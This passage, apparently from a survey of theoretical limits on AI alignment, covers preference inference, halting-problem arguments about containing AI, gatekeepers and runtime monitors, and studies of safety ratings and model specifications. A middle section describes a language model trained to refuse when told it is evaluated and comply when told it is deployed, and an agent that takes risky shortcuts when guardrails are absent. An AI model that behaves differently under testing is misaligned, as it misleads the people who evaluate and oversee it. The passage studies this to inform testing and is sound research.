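Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, because unlimited sensor faults remove any connection between the readings and the true reward. They then assume that the sensor is reliable in some states, such as in the laboratory, and faulty in only a limited number of others. Even then, a robot that learns only from its own sensor can do almost as badly as possible. They recommend richer sources of data, such as stories from which the robot can learn what people value.

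### Preferring simple explanations

Preferring simple explanations usually gets around no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that it does not help here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and describe three "degenerate" pairs that are compatible with any policy:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy mechanically.
- The person wants only to take exactly the actions they take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
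- The person hates exactly the actions they take, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These pairs imply that the student cares about nothing, got exactly what they wanted, or would have preferred to do anything else at every moment. None of these interpretations is useful for helping the student.

Yet the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. The shortest program for a compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A few more turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, where c is the length of the extra instructions.

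A similar trick reverses the person's preferences. If we replace R with −R and the planner with one that flips the sign of its input before planning, the two changes cancel out and the policy stays the same. The new pair is again at most c bits longer than the original.

The value of c depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small, and leave it to intuition how small it has to be. They acknowledge that the argument fails in some contrived languages, such as one that encodes the true pair as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long code. The steps of the argument therefore differ in strength:

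| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function is compatible with any policy | Proved |
| Every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret | Proved, for the worst case |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair | Proved for a given c; that c is small is a judgement about languages |
| The reversed pair is within c bits of the true one | Proved for a given c; that c is small is a judgement about languages |
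| The true pair is much longer than the shortest pair | Conjecture with informal arguments |

The conjecture matters because, without it, the true pair might be the shortest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair that matches human judgement must contain a huge amount of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such differences. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

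These arguments make it likely that the true pair is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the brain combines wants with a flawed way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour might contain the true pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. But the brain may not separate the two, and then an observer would have to add information about how to divide them. The conjecture is plausible, but no one has proved or disproved it.

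Explanations of "comparable complexity" can still differ greatly in probability, because under a simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the reversed pair is 2 bits longer than the true one, it is a quarter as likely, and if it is 20 bits longer, it is about a millionth as likely. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the reversed pair is longer, and a different programming language may change which one is.

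Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would rule out all three pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a person who acts mechanically in some situations and wants exactly what they do in the rest.

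### Why unlimited data does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible state. Even then, the person's preferences are undetermined, so more observation would not help.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a person is rational and a 10 per cent chance that they are the perverse planner. Before the person chooses, A and B are equally likely to be the favourite. When the person picks A, the observer becomes 90 per cent sure that they like A, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. After a million more choices of A, the observer is still 90 per cent sure, because a rational person who likes A and a perverse planner who likes B would make the same choices. By contrast, eleven independent ratings, each correct 90 per cent of the time, left almost no doubt about a verdict.

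More of the right messages would fix the shortage of bits behind Cao's floor and the bound on a safe reward function. Here, no number of bits about behaviour can distinguish one compatible pair of planner and reward function from another. Observing the person in new situations can separate reward functions if the observer knows how the person plans. Without that knowledge, it doesn't help, because for each new choice some planner makes it fit the wrong reward function.

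The result covers every algorithm that learns only from behaviour, however large the network or the data set. It does not apply to a designer who writes down the objective, because the designer supplies the information that behaviour leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Spizzirri, cite Hume to make the point that the observer needs a further premise.

### A few shared assumptions

Such a premise need not be elaborate. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often reach the same judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

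In the example with A and B, if we assume that the person picks the option they like better 90 per cent of the time and that their mistakes are independent of one another, eleven choices reveal as much as the eleven ratings did. The problem is then an ordinary shortage of data again.

The most common assumption of this kind is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to e to the power of β times its value, where β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 1, someone who picks A over B 90 per cent of the time values it 2.2 units more, and someone who picks it 60 per cent of the time values it 0.4 units more. At β = 2 both differences are half as large, so the observer needs to know β to work out how strongly the person prefers A. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses simulated people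 with biases such as short-sightedness and optimism to test a method that estimates β before inferring the reward.

Observing people's behaviour can make an algorithm's estimate of what they want less accurate if it makes the wrong assumption about their biases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and tried to recover their reward functions. When the algorithm treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its prior, the estimate it started with before seeing any behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias improved the results, even when the algorithm was wrong about the bias's strength.

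A person with a known bias can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational person. In a driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right, while one who prefers to go slowly stays in lane. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues found that all but one of the types of irrationality they tested made inference more accurate at some strength. Inference is difficult because the observer doesn't know which kind of irrationality the person has, not because the person is irrational.

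Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is not enough, since a person who always pursues the opposite of what they want also plans consistently. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the reward function in some tasks. For example, if we know that a chess player wants to win, their moves reveal how they plan, and we can use this to interpret their play in a variant where we don't know their goal.

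Shah and colleagues got mixed results. Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but they represented the planner with a neural network, and its inaccuracies outweighed the gains from learning the biases. The experiments used simulated agents in simple navigation tasks, so they provide little evidence about what a much better network could do. Shah and colleagues also concede that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, the mistakes someone makes in chess under time pressure may not help predict how they choose a pension.

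### Is text more than behaviour?

People also write about what they want, and the student may write, "I should have started earlier." But in Armstrong and Mindermann's model, writing a sentence is an action like any other. A planner that mechanically produces the student's behaviour also produces that sentence, and a perverse planner produces it even though the student has no regrets. Theorem 1 therefore still holds if every text ever written is added to the data.

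Still, text contains people's interpretations of one another, which a record of choices lacks. Novels, advice columns and psychology textbooks are full of claims that somebody misjudged the time, gave in to temptation or lied about their motives. A system could learn from enough examples to predict how people would interpret a new case. It would then have learned which normative assumptions people make when they judge one another.

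The text cannot supply the decision to rely on those judgements, so a designer has to add an instruction such as "interpret people as thoughtful people interpret one another". This instruction can be short, like other specifications that point to a source. Text therefore does not refute the theorem, but it may make the missing premise easy to provide. How much current models have learned about those judgements is an empirical question.

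The instruction also has limits. People disagree about what is rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about this after hearing an argument. People sometimes write insincerely, and they often don't notice their own biases. A system that interprets us as we interpret one another will share our mistakes, including those nearly everyone makes.

The inside of the brain might provide better evidence. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob is acting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which part of the algorithm represents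 the cards, and that again takes interpretation.

### Objectives that tests cannot tell apart

Developers face a related problem when they test a trained system to find out what objective it learned. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies systems that can detect signs of being tested, such as the typical wording of a safety benchmark.

The main theorem assumes that the tests cover only finitely many interactions, that the system's behaviour can depend on signs of a test, and that two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test in the set can distinguish the two objectives. The proof is that both objectives give every possible test record the same probability, so repeating the tests doesn't help.

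The theorem is true, but its third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The important question is whether real systems could have such objectives, and Santos-Grueiro offers two demonstrations that they could.

One example is a simulated agent that has to cross a grid with pools of lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half of the time in the new layouts used after testing. A robust agent always avoids the lava, while a conditional agent takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the conditional agent 0.008 per cent. In the new layouts, their failure rates were 0.024 and 48 per cent.

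The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and "comply" when told that it was deployed. It did this perfectly on new prompts. This establishes that a language model can learn to behave differently under test. It isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such models, because Santos-Grueiro trained this one specifically to do so.

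The switch was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 16 per cent of 2,880 cases. It gave neither label in two thirds of the cases, and it output "comply" once. It had apparently learned to react to particular phrases rather than to the general idea of being tested. A tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd.

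Santos-Grueiro also proves a more encouraging bound. The less information a system has about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If its inputs contain I bits about this, and both situations are equally likely, the probability of any given behaviour differs by at most √(2I). With 0.005 bits, that is at most 10 percentage points. Developers can therefore make tests more reliable by making them look like real use. But the bound is little help against rare disasters, because guaranteeing a difference of at most one in a million would require inputs that contain no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³ bits.

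This limit is less fundamental than Armstrong and Mindermann's. The conditional agent behaves differently once the guardrails are removed, so testers can detect it by observing it without them. No choice made by the person who picks A over B can distinguish between the compatible pairs, because they all predict the same choice in every situation. Santos-Grueiro recommends examining a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. That could expose a rule such as "take the shortcut if there are no guardrails" before it causes harm, provided that researchers can recognise the rule.

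## Arguments from the halting problem

Testing a system shows how it behaves in the situations the testers try, and reading its code might show how it would behave in the rest. Computability theory, which studies what procedures can compute in principle, limits what reading the code can reveal. Several papers conclude from this limit that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI system.

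### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text, whether it will eventually halt (finish) or run forever. Running a program for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but no amount of waiting will show that it never halts. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it ever finds one depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which is still an open problem.

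Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure solves the halting problem for every program. Berry's paradox offers one way to see why. Bédard (2025) explains the paradox in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with the phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has nineteen syllables, so it describes a number that supposedly has no description that short.

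Suppose a halting checker, a program of a million bits, could always determine correctly whether a given program halts. We could then write a second program that uses the checker to find every halting program shorter than two million bits, runs each one to the end, and prints the smallest whole number that none of them printed. The second program consists of the checker and a little extra code, so it is itself shorter than two million bits, and it halts because it runs only programs that halt. It therefore prints a number that no halting program shorter than two million bits prints, even though it is one of those programs. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

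Rice's theorem extends this to other questions about what programs do. Bédard's example is whether a program adds 1 to its input. Given any program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then adds 1 to its own input. The new program is an adder if and only if T halts, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program is an adder would also solve the halting problem. The theorem covers every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

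### A program that harms people if another program halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the halting problem to harm. They imagine a guard that inspects a program and its input, and lets the program run only if it will not harm anyone. They then describe a program that runs another program, T, cut off from the outside world, and then executes HarmHumans(). This program causes harm if and only if T halts. A guard that classified every program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such guard can exist.

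In this argument, a program does harm if and only if it executes HarmHumans(), so "never execute HarmHumans()" is a complete specification. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume at the outset that a perfectly reliable set of control strategies has been stated in a precise programming language. The argument shows that no general procedure can check in advance whether a program complies.

The result therefore does not support Young's comparison between incomplete rules for harm and the halting problem. A closer analogy would be to treat a rulebook as a program and ask whether its verdicts match the correct ones in every case. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer this for all rulebooks. But the question makes sense only if a correct standard already exists, and a rulebook may match that standard even if nobody can prove it. At most, the analogy shows that people might have a complete specification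 without knowing it.

### One checker for all programs, or a proof about one program

The theorem rules out a single procedure that judges all programs, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is harmless on every input. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

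Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligent system would have to be able to run any program. CSER replies that engineers could design a highly capable system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

Even a system that runs arbitrary programs may have properties that are easy to guarantee. For example, a computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever program it runs. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the harmful operation is always available. This may be realistic for a system with broad access to the world, but designers have some control over what a system can access.

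Alfonseca and colleagues also write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but nonzero error rate when they judge whether a machine is harmful. This doesn't follow either. A checker can avoid wrong verdicts by declining to judge some programs. If it approves only programs it can prove harmless, it will never approve a harmful one, though it will also fail to approve some harmless ones.

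The paper illustrates how hard prediction is with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. In 2021 the record for programs with five states was 4,098 symbols, and nobody had determined whether about 40 other five-state programs ever halt. An online collaboration settled all the five-state cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. The general halting problem remains undecidable, but people can still solve hard instances one by one.

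### What evidence can confirm about a program

Pérez-Acle's paper gives the most careful account of what checking can achieve. In its scenario, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook and accepts a verdict only if it comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. A rulebook is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict.

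The results differ between three norms:

| Norm | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A finite record can show that a program has violated the first norm, because nothing the program does later can undo the violation. It can't show compliance, which depends on everything the program will ever do. For the second norm, a finite record may not reveal even a violation. If one run has published more than the other, the run that has published less may be leaking the secret by staying silent, or it may just be slow. The third norm has a similar problem, because an unanswered request may still be answered later.

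Pérez-Acle proves that, for norms about visible behaviour, certificates can confirm compliance in all cases if and only if some finite record is always enough to settle it. For people who write rules for software, this means that a program can visibly satisfy "publish a signed statement before acting" but not "never leak anything".

Even given the table, compliance is sometimes certain. If a program's code does not contain the forbidden operation and cannot call it indirectly, the program complies, and that fact is a certificate. But no sound rulebook can have a certificate for every compliant program. Pérez-Acle estimates that a sound rulebook n bits long leaves out at least one compliant program of roughly the same length, so a one-megabyte rulebook misses a program of about one megabyte.

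The omission does not show that norms cannot be specified, because the norm's definition correctly classifies the omitted program as compliant. It means that the gatekeeper rejects a harmless program. Every compliant program is also listed in some sound rulebook, since a rulebook that lists only that program is sound, but the difficulty is knowing that the program complies.

Pérez-Acle states that each of the three norms has a short, exact description in ordinary arithmetic. The first requires that, for every number t, the program does not perform the forbidden operation within its first t steps. The gatekeeper knows the norm and can read the code, so the obstacle is "computational, not informational".

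#### Time limits and typical programs

If programs have a time limit, their behavior within it is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run each program in isolation until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take about as long as the time limit on some programs. A computer with 300 bits of memory can be in 2³⁰⁰ states, so a check that waits for a state to recur may be impractical even though it is finite. Yao proves a related result, that checking safety is coNP-complete for systems with finitely many inputs.

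Typical programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden operation. Among the longest programs that did, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any length.

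For the norm about secrets, longer tests did not remove all the errors. Depending on program length, between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs failed the test however long it ran. These failing programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so at any given moment one run was ahead of the other.

The error rates exclude programs whose correct label Pérez-Acle's methods could not determine, which may include the hardest cases. Random programs also differ from the ones an AI assistant writes to do a job, and even more from those an attacker writes. Still, the simulations support CSER's view that undecidability rarely hinders predictions about ordinary programs.

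#### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations exactly when there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other harmless programs can be included or left out as convenient, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to identify every harmless program. If it must always reach a decision, a procedure must be able to decide whether any given program is on the list. If it may keep some programs waiting, the procedure only has to eventually confirm each program that is on the list.

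Engineers already use such lists. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to an operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that a simple checker verifies. Other methods restrict programs as they run instead of proving them safe beforehand. The Ethereum network limits how much computation each transaction may use, and a runtime monitor blocks a forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

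A crude list can exclude many safe programs. In tests on very small models of programs, Pérez-Acle admitted only models that did not contain the forbidden operation. This rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Finite models like these can be classified exactly, so a better method could have admitted all the safe ones.

### Chaitin's theorem

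The arguments about entropy concern how much information reaches a system, while the halting problem concerns what a system can compute. Answering one question does not always answer the other. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes a very short message that lets its recipient work out which programs up to a given length halt. For example, there are 2,097,151 programs of at most 20 bits, and a 21-bit message can state how many of them halt. The recipient runs all the programs in parallel until that many have halted, and then knows that the rest never will.

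So 21 bits are enough to determine more than two million yes-or-no verdicts, although the recipient may have to wait a very long time for the last program to halt. The definition of halting already fixes every verdict, but no single procedure can work out the 21 bits and the corresponding numbers for all longer programs. Undecidability is therefore a different obstacle from a shortage of information.

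A theorem by Gregory Chaitin, published in full in "Information-theoretic limitations of formal systems" (1974), states that a mathematical theory can't prove that any particular string is much more complex than the theory itself. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

The proof again uses Berry's paradox. Suppose the axioms and rules of a theory take 10,000 bits to write down, and that the theory proves only true statements. We write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that a particular string has a complexity of more than 15,000 bits, and then prints that string. If the search takes another 5,000 bits of code, the whole program is 15,000 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program of 15,000 bits can print. The theory therefore contains no such proof.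 Adding axioms raises the limit, but only by about the number of bits the new axioms contain.

In the counting argument, the labels of all 1,048,576 situations with 20 features form a string of 1,048,576 bits. Nearly all strings of that length have a complexity of more than 15,000 bits, but the theory cannot prove this of any particular string. Even someone who had the complete table of human verdicts could not use the theory to prove that the table's shortest specification is longer than 15,000 bits.

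Chaitin's theorem is therefore an obstacle to proving that human values are too complex to write down. Yudkowsky's thesis that values are complex and Yao's premise that safety rules can hardly be compressed may both be true, but no one can prove that the shortest specification exceeds a certain length. Proving that a short specification exists is easier, because it only requires finding a short program that prints the table.

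The theorem also limits what designers can know about their own specifications. Bédard calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. There are infinitely many elegant programs, but any one theory can prove only finitely many of them to be elegant. A designer with a correct specification of two million bits might never be able to prove that it is the shortest, though it would work just as well without the proof.

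Pérez-Acle places the result about n-bit rulebooks in the same tradition. In both cases, the amount of information in a set of rules limits what the rules can prove, but not what a specification can state.

### Building systems from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They conclude that engineers should build systems whose alignment follows from their construction. Engineers would start with a few parts proven to halt and to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve both properties. This yields infinitely many systems with the same guarantee.

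Developers can make an AI system halt relatively easily. An ordinary neural network computes its output in a fixed number of steps, so it always finishes. A language model could in principle keep adding text forever, but developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs another limit, which a simple counter can provide. A learned objective, such as a reward model built from an ordinary neural network, also always finishes scoring an answer.

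If a system always halts and its inputs have a fixed size, whether it is aligned is decidable, because someone could check every input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking them all is impractical. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 characters at 8 bits each.

They therefore suggest a filter. A judge function takes an input and the system's output, and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the output, the system gives a default answer that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every answer from any system that halts passes the judge, and nobody has to understand the network or test all its inputs. The filter adds some computing time, and the answer is less useful whenever the default is used.

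The main limitation is that Melo and colleagues assume someone has already supplied the judge function, which is the specification. If the judge function is a reward model trained on human ratings, the filter guarantees only that the reward model accepts the answer. A system that searches hard for answers the judge function accepts may find bad ones that it accepts by mistake.

Alignment is also harder to preserve than halting. If two programs halt, running one after the other halts too. But two payments that a judge approves separately may together exceed the account balance. The construction requires operations that preserve alignment, and Melo and colleagues do not show that useful ones exist for an agent acting in the world. They also stress that making alignment decidable does not make a system aligned.

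They also propose subtracting from the system's utility a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any possible reward. They claim that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system actually maximises that utility, which engineers would have to verify. A counter that cuts the system off works whatever the system's goal is.

### From "no checker for all systems" to "no safe general system"

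Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita bases a reply to Melo and colleagues on Trakhtenbrot's theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The 1950 theorem implies that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that hold in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita treats possible computers and their surroundings as finite structures, and infers that nobody can certify safety across all of them.

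The theorem rules out only a single procedure that decides all statements. A particular statement may still have an easy proof that covers every finite structure at once. For example, one short argument proves that a program that counts down to zero halts from any starting number.

The paper's main new theorem is about systems that rewrite themselves, with an update rule that turns each version into the next. The theorem is that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every system whether the update changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a procedure can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

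The theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a system counts as safe if it answers yes to "Is the door shut?" The update rule works as follows:

- If the old version says that the lock is on, the new version gives the same answer about the door.
- If the old version says that the lock is off, the new version says that the door is open.
- The answer about the lock stays the same, and the version number goes up by one.

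This rule meets the theorem's conditions. No procedure can decide for every system whether the update preserves its status, because some systems never return an answer about the lock, and no procedure can identify all of those. But a system that starts with the door shut and the lock on remains safe forever, because its first version is safe and each update preserves both answers. What it computes keeps changing, because its version number keeps rising.

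Real systems that rewrite themselves would be far more complicated, and people may be unable to find a proof like this for them. This difficulty is a reason to restrict which updates a system may make, for instance by requiring a protected component to approve them. It doesn't show that generality and lasting safety are incompatible.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any verifier which observes a system's behaviour on only finitely many inputs can miss violations on others. The paper extends this to every verifier that halts, since none can test infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can read the code instead, and one pass through a program's text may show that the forbidden operation is absent, which rules out violations on all inputs.

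A similar problem affects the argument about supervisors. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a general system can supervise a general system, so the supervisor needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This overlooks how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. With proof-carrying code, a small fixed program can check proofs written by a far more capable system. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method and notes that it prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long.

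Gumbau Mezquita grants that whether any actual system will become unsafe in a way its verifier misses is an empirical question. The paper still argues that safety and generality conflict structurally, so verifiably safe general AI is not just beyond the reach of current technology. The theorems support a weaker claim, that no single method can certify all general systems.

#### Is alignment unsolvable?

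Großmann goes further and lists "alignment is not solvable" as one of three main claims, supporting it partly with results from complexity theory. For example, verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Großmann considers worst-case analysis appropriate for anyone who asks for general guarantees.

A "general guarantee" can mean either a method that works for every system or a guarantee that one system behaves well in every situation it will face. The hardness results count against the first. People who want to use a particular system need the second, and its designers can choose an architecture that makes a proof easier. It is an open question whether they can do this for a system as capable as today's language models, and the worst-case theorems do not settle it.

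Großmann also cites Alfonseca and colleagues for the claim that no procedure can decide, while a system is running, whether an action will cause harm. But their theorem is about predicting a program's behaviour before it runs. A monitor can catch every attempt at a specified forbidden operation, as Pérez-Acle's result for prohibitions implies. Großmann's worry is more convincing when an action looks harmless and the harm comes years later. A monitor would then have to predict the consequences, but this is difficult mostly for lack of knowledge about the world.

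Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal Großmann discusses, addresses this directly. It combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to give guarantees about how likely harm is. Großmann objects that these guarantees depend on the specification and the model being correct, and that an accurate model of an open and changing environment is a lot to assume. That objection seems right, and it would apply even if the verifier could solve the halting problem.

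Großmann's strongest argument is that even rare failures add up when a system is used often enough. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. Failures may also spread when systems copy themselves or affect one another. How serious these failures are depends on how much damage each one does and whether people can repair it. Developers have to find this out by studying the systems they deploy.

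## Evidence from language models trained on ratings and written principles

Developers train today's language models partly on people's ratings of answers and partly on documents that describe how the models should behave. A model may misbehave because the ratings and documents don't determine what it should do in a given case, or because they do and it does something else. Only the first kind of failure is evidence that the specification is incomplete, and several experiments help distinguish the two.

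### How much people disagree about harm

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, measured how much people disagree about whether a chatbot's answers are safe. They recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe answer. They then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated all 350 conversations, whereas most datasets of this kind have three to five raters per conversation.

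Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60 per cent of the 36,400 verdicts were "safe", 33 per cent were "unsafe" and 6 per cent were "unsure".

The entropy of these pooled verdicts is about 1.2 bits, but part of that comes from differences between conversations. The entropy within a single conversation reflects only disagreement, as in these two invented ones:

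| Conversation | Safe | Unsafe | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 101 | 2 | 1 | 0.22 bits |
| Contested | 52 | 42 | 10 | 1.35 bits |

Even with unlimited data, someone who knows only the contested conversation can't correctly predict a randomly chosen rater's verdict more than half the time. But a model that assigns probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent to the three verdicts describes the spread of opinion almost perfectly.

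A model could even store the exact split of verdicts among these raters. There are 5,565 ways to divide 104 raters among three verdicts, so the split for one conversation takes 12.4 bits, and the splits for all 350 take about 550 bytes. Estimating the split in the whole population is harder. If 40 per cent of people consider a reply unsafe, a random sample of 104 raters typically misses that figure by 5 percentage points, and a sample of five by 22. If half the population considers a reply safe, all five raters in a sample will call it safe one time in 32. A dataset with few ratings per conversation can therefore miss disagreement that more ratings would reveal.

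Some of the spread may be due to error. If raters had an independent 2 per cent chance of answering "yes" to each question by mistake, 28 per cent of their overall verdicts on a harmless conversation would be "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating such noise from sincere disagreement needs more work.

A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of them. In most of these cases, the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. More ratings would only establish more precisely what the majority thinks. The developer would still have to decide whether the experts or the public define the true objective, and researchers often leave that decision implicit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 widely cited papers on value alignment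 and found that most do not define values and rely on people's preferences instead.

### Two written specifications

A developer can also write such decisions down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Both companies use these documents in training.

OpenAI acknowledges that the goals behind its *Model Spec* (2025) can conflict, so the document ranks instructions by authority. The levels, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users cannot override the root-level rules against helping to build a bomb, but they can override the default against abuse by asking for a humorous insult, because that default has less authority than a user's request.

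For cases that the ranking doesn't settle, the document offers general goals, lists of considerations, and worked examples of difficult borderline cases. For instance, a model that acts on a user's behalf should favour actions it can reverse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the document to a national constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings. OpenAI keeps adding such rulings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should treat false premises.

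Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It has a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons of mass destruction, and a general order of priorities that puts safety ahead of helpfulness. Most of the text explains Anthropic's reasons, so that Claude can apply them to cases nobody listed. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the whole document most coherent.

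Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, extracted 205 testable statements from Anthropic's document and 197 from OpenAI's. But much of the guidance, particularly Anthropic's, also refers the model to what it has already learned about ethics from human writing.

### Stress-testing the principles

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for cases that written principles don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values. In one example, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50 per cent. Doing exactly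 what the user asks conflicts with giving good business advice.

The researchers also generated two variants of each request, with the user leaning towards a different value in each. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests and selected 300,000 for their main analysis.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing the value to 6 for strongly favouring it. An automated process matched every model's answer to a point on this scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the two values, and used the higher figure. If six models score 1 and six score 5, for example, the standard deviation is 2. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which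 is possible only if at least two models are 3 or more points apart.

At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. These numbers are weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts. The models also come from four companies with different principles, so their disagreement does not show that any one company's document has a gap.

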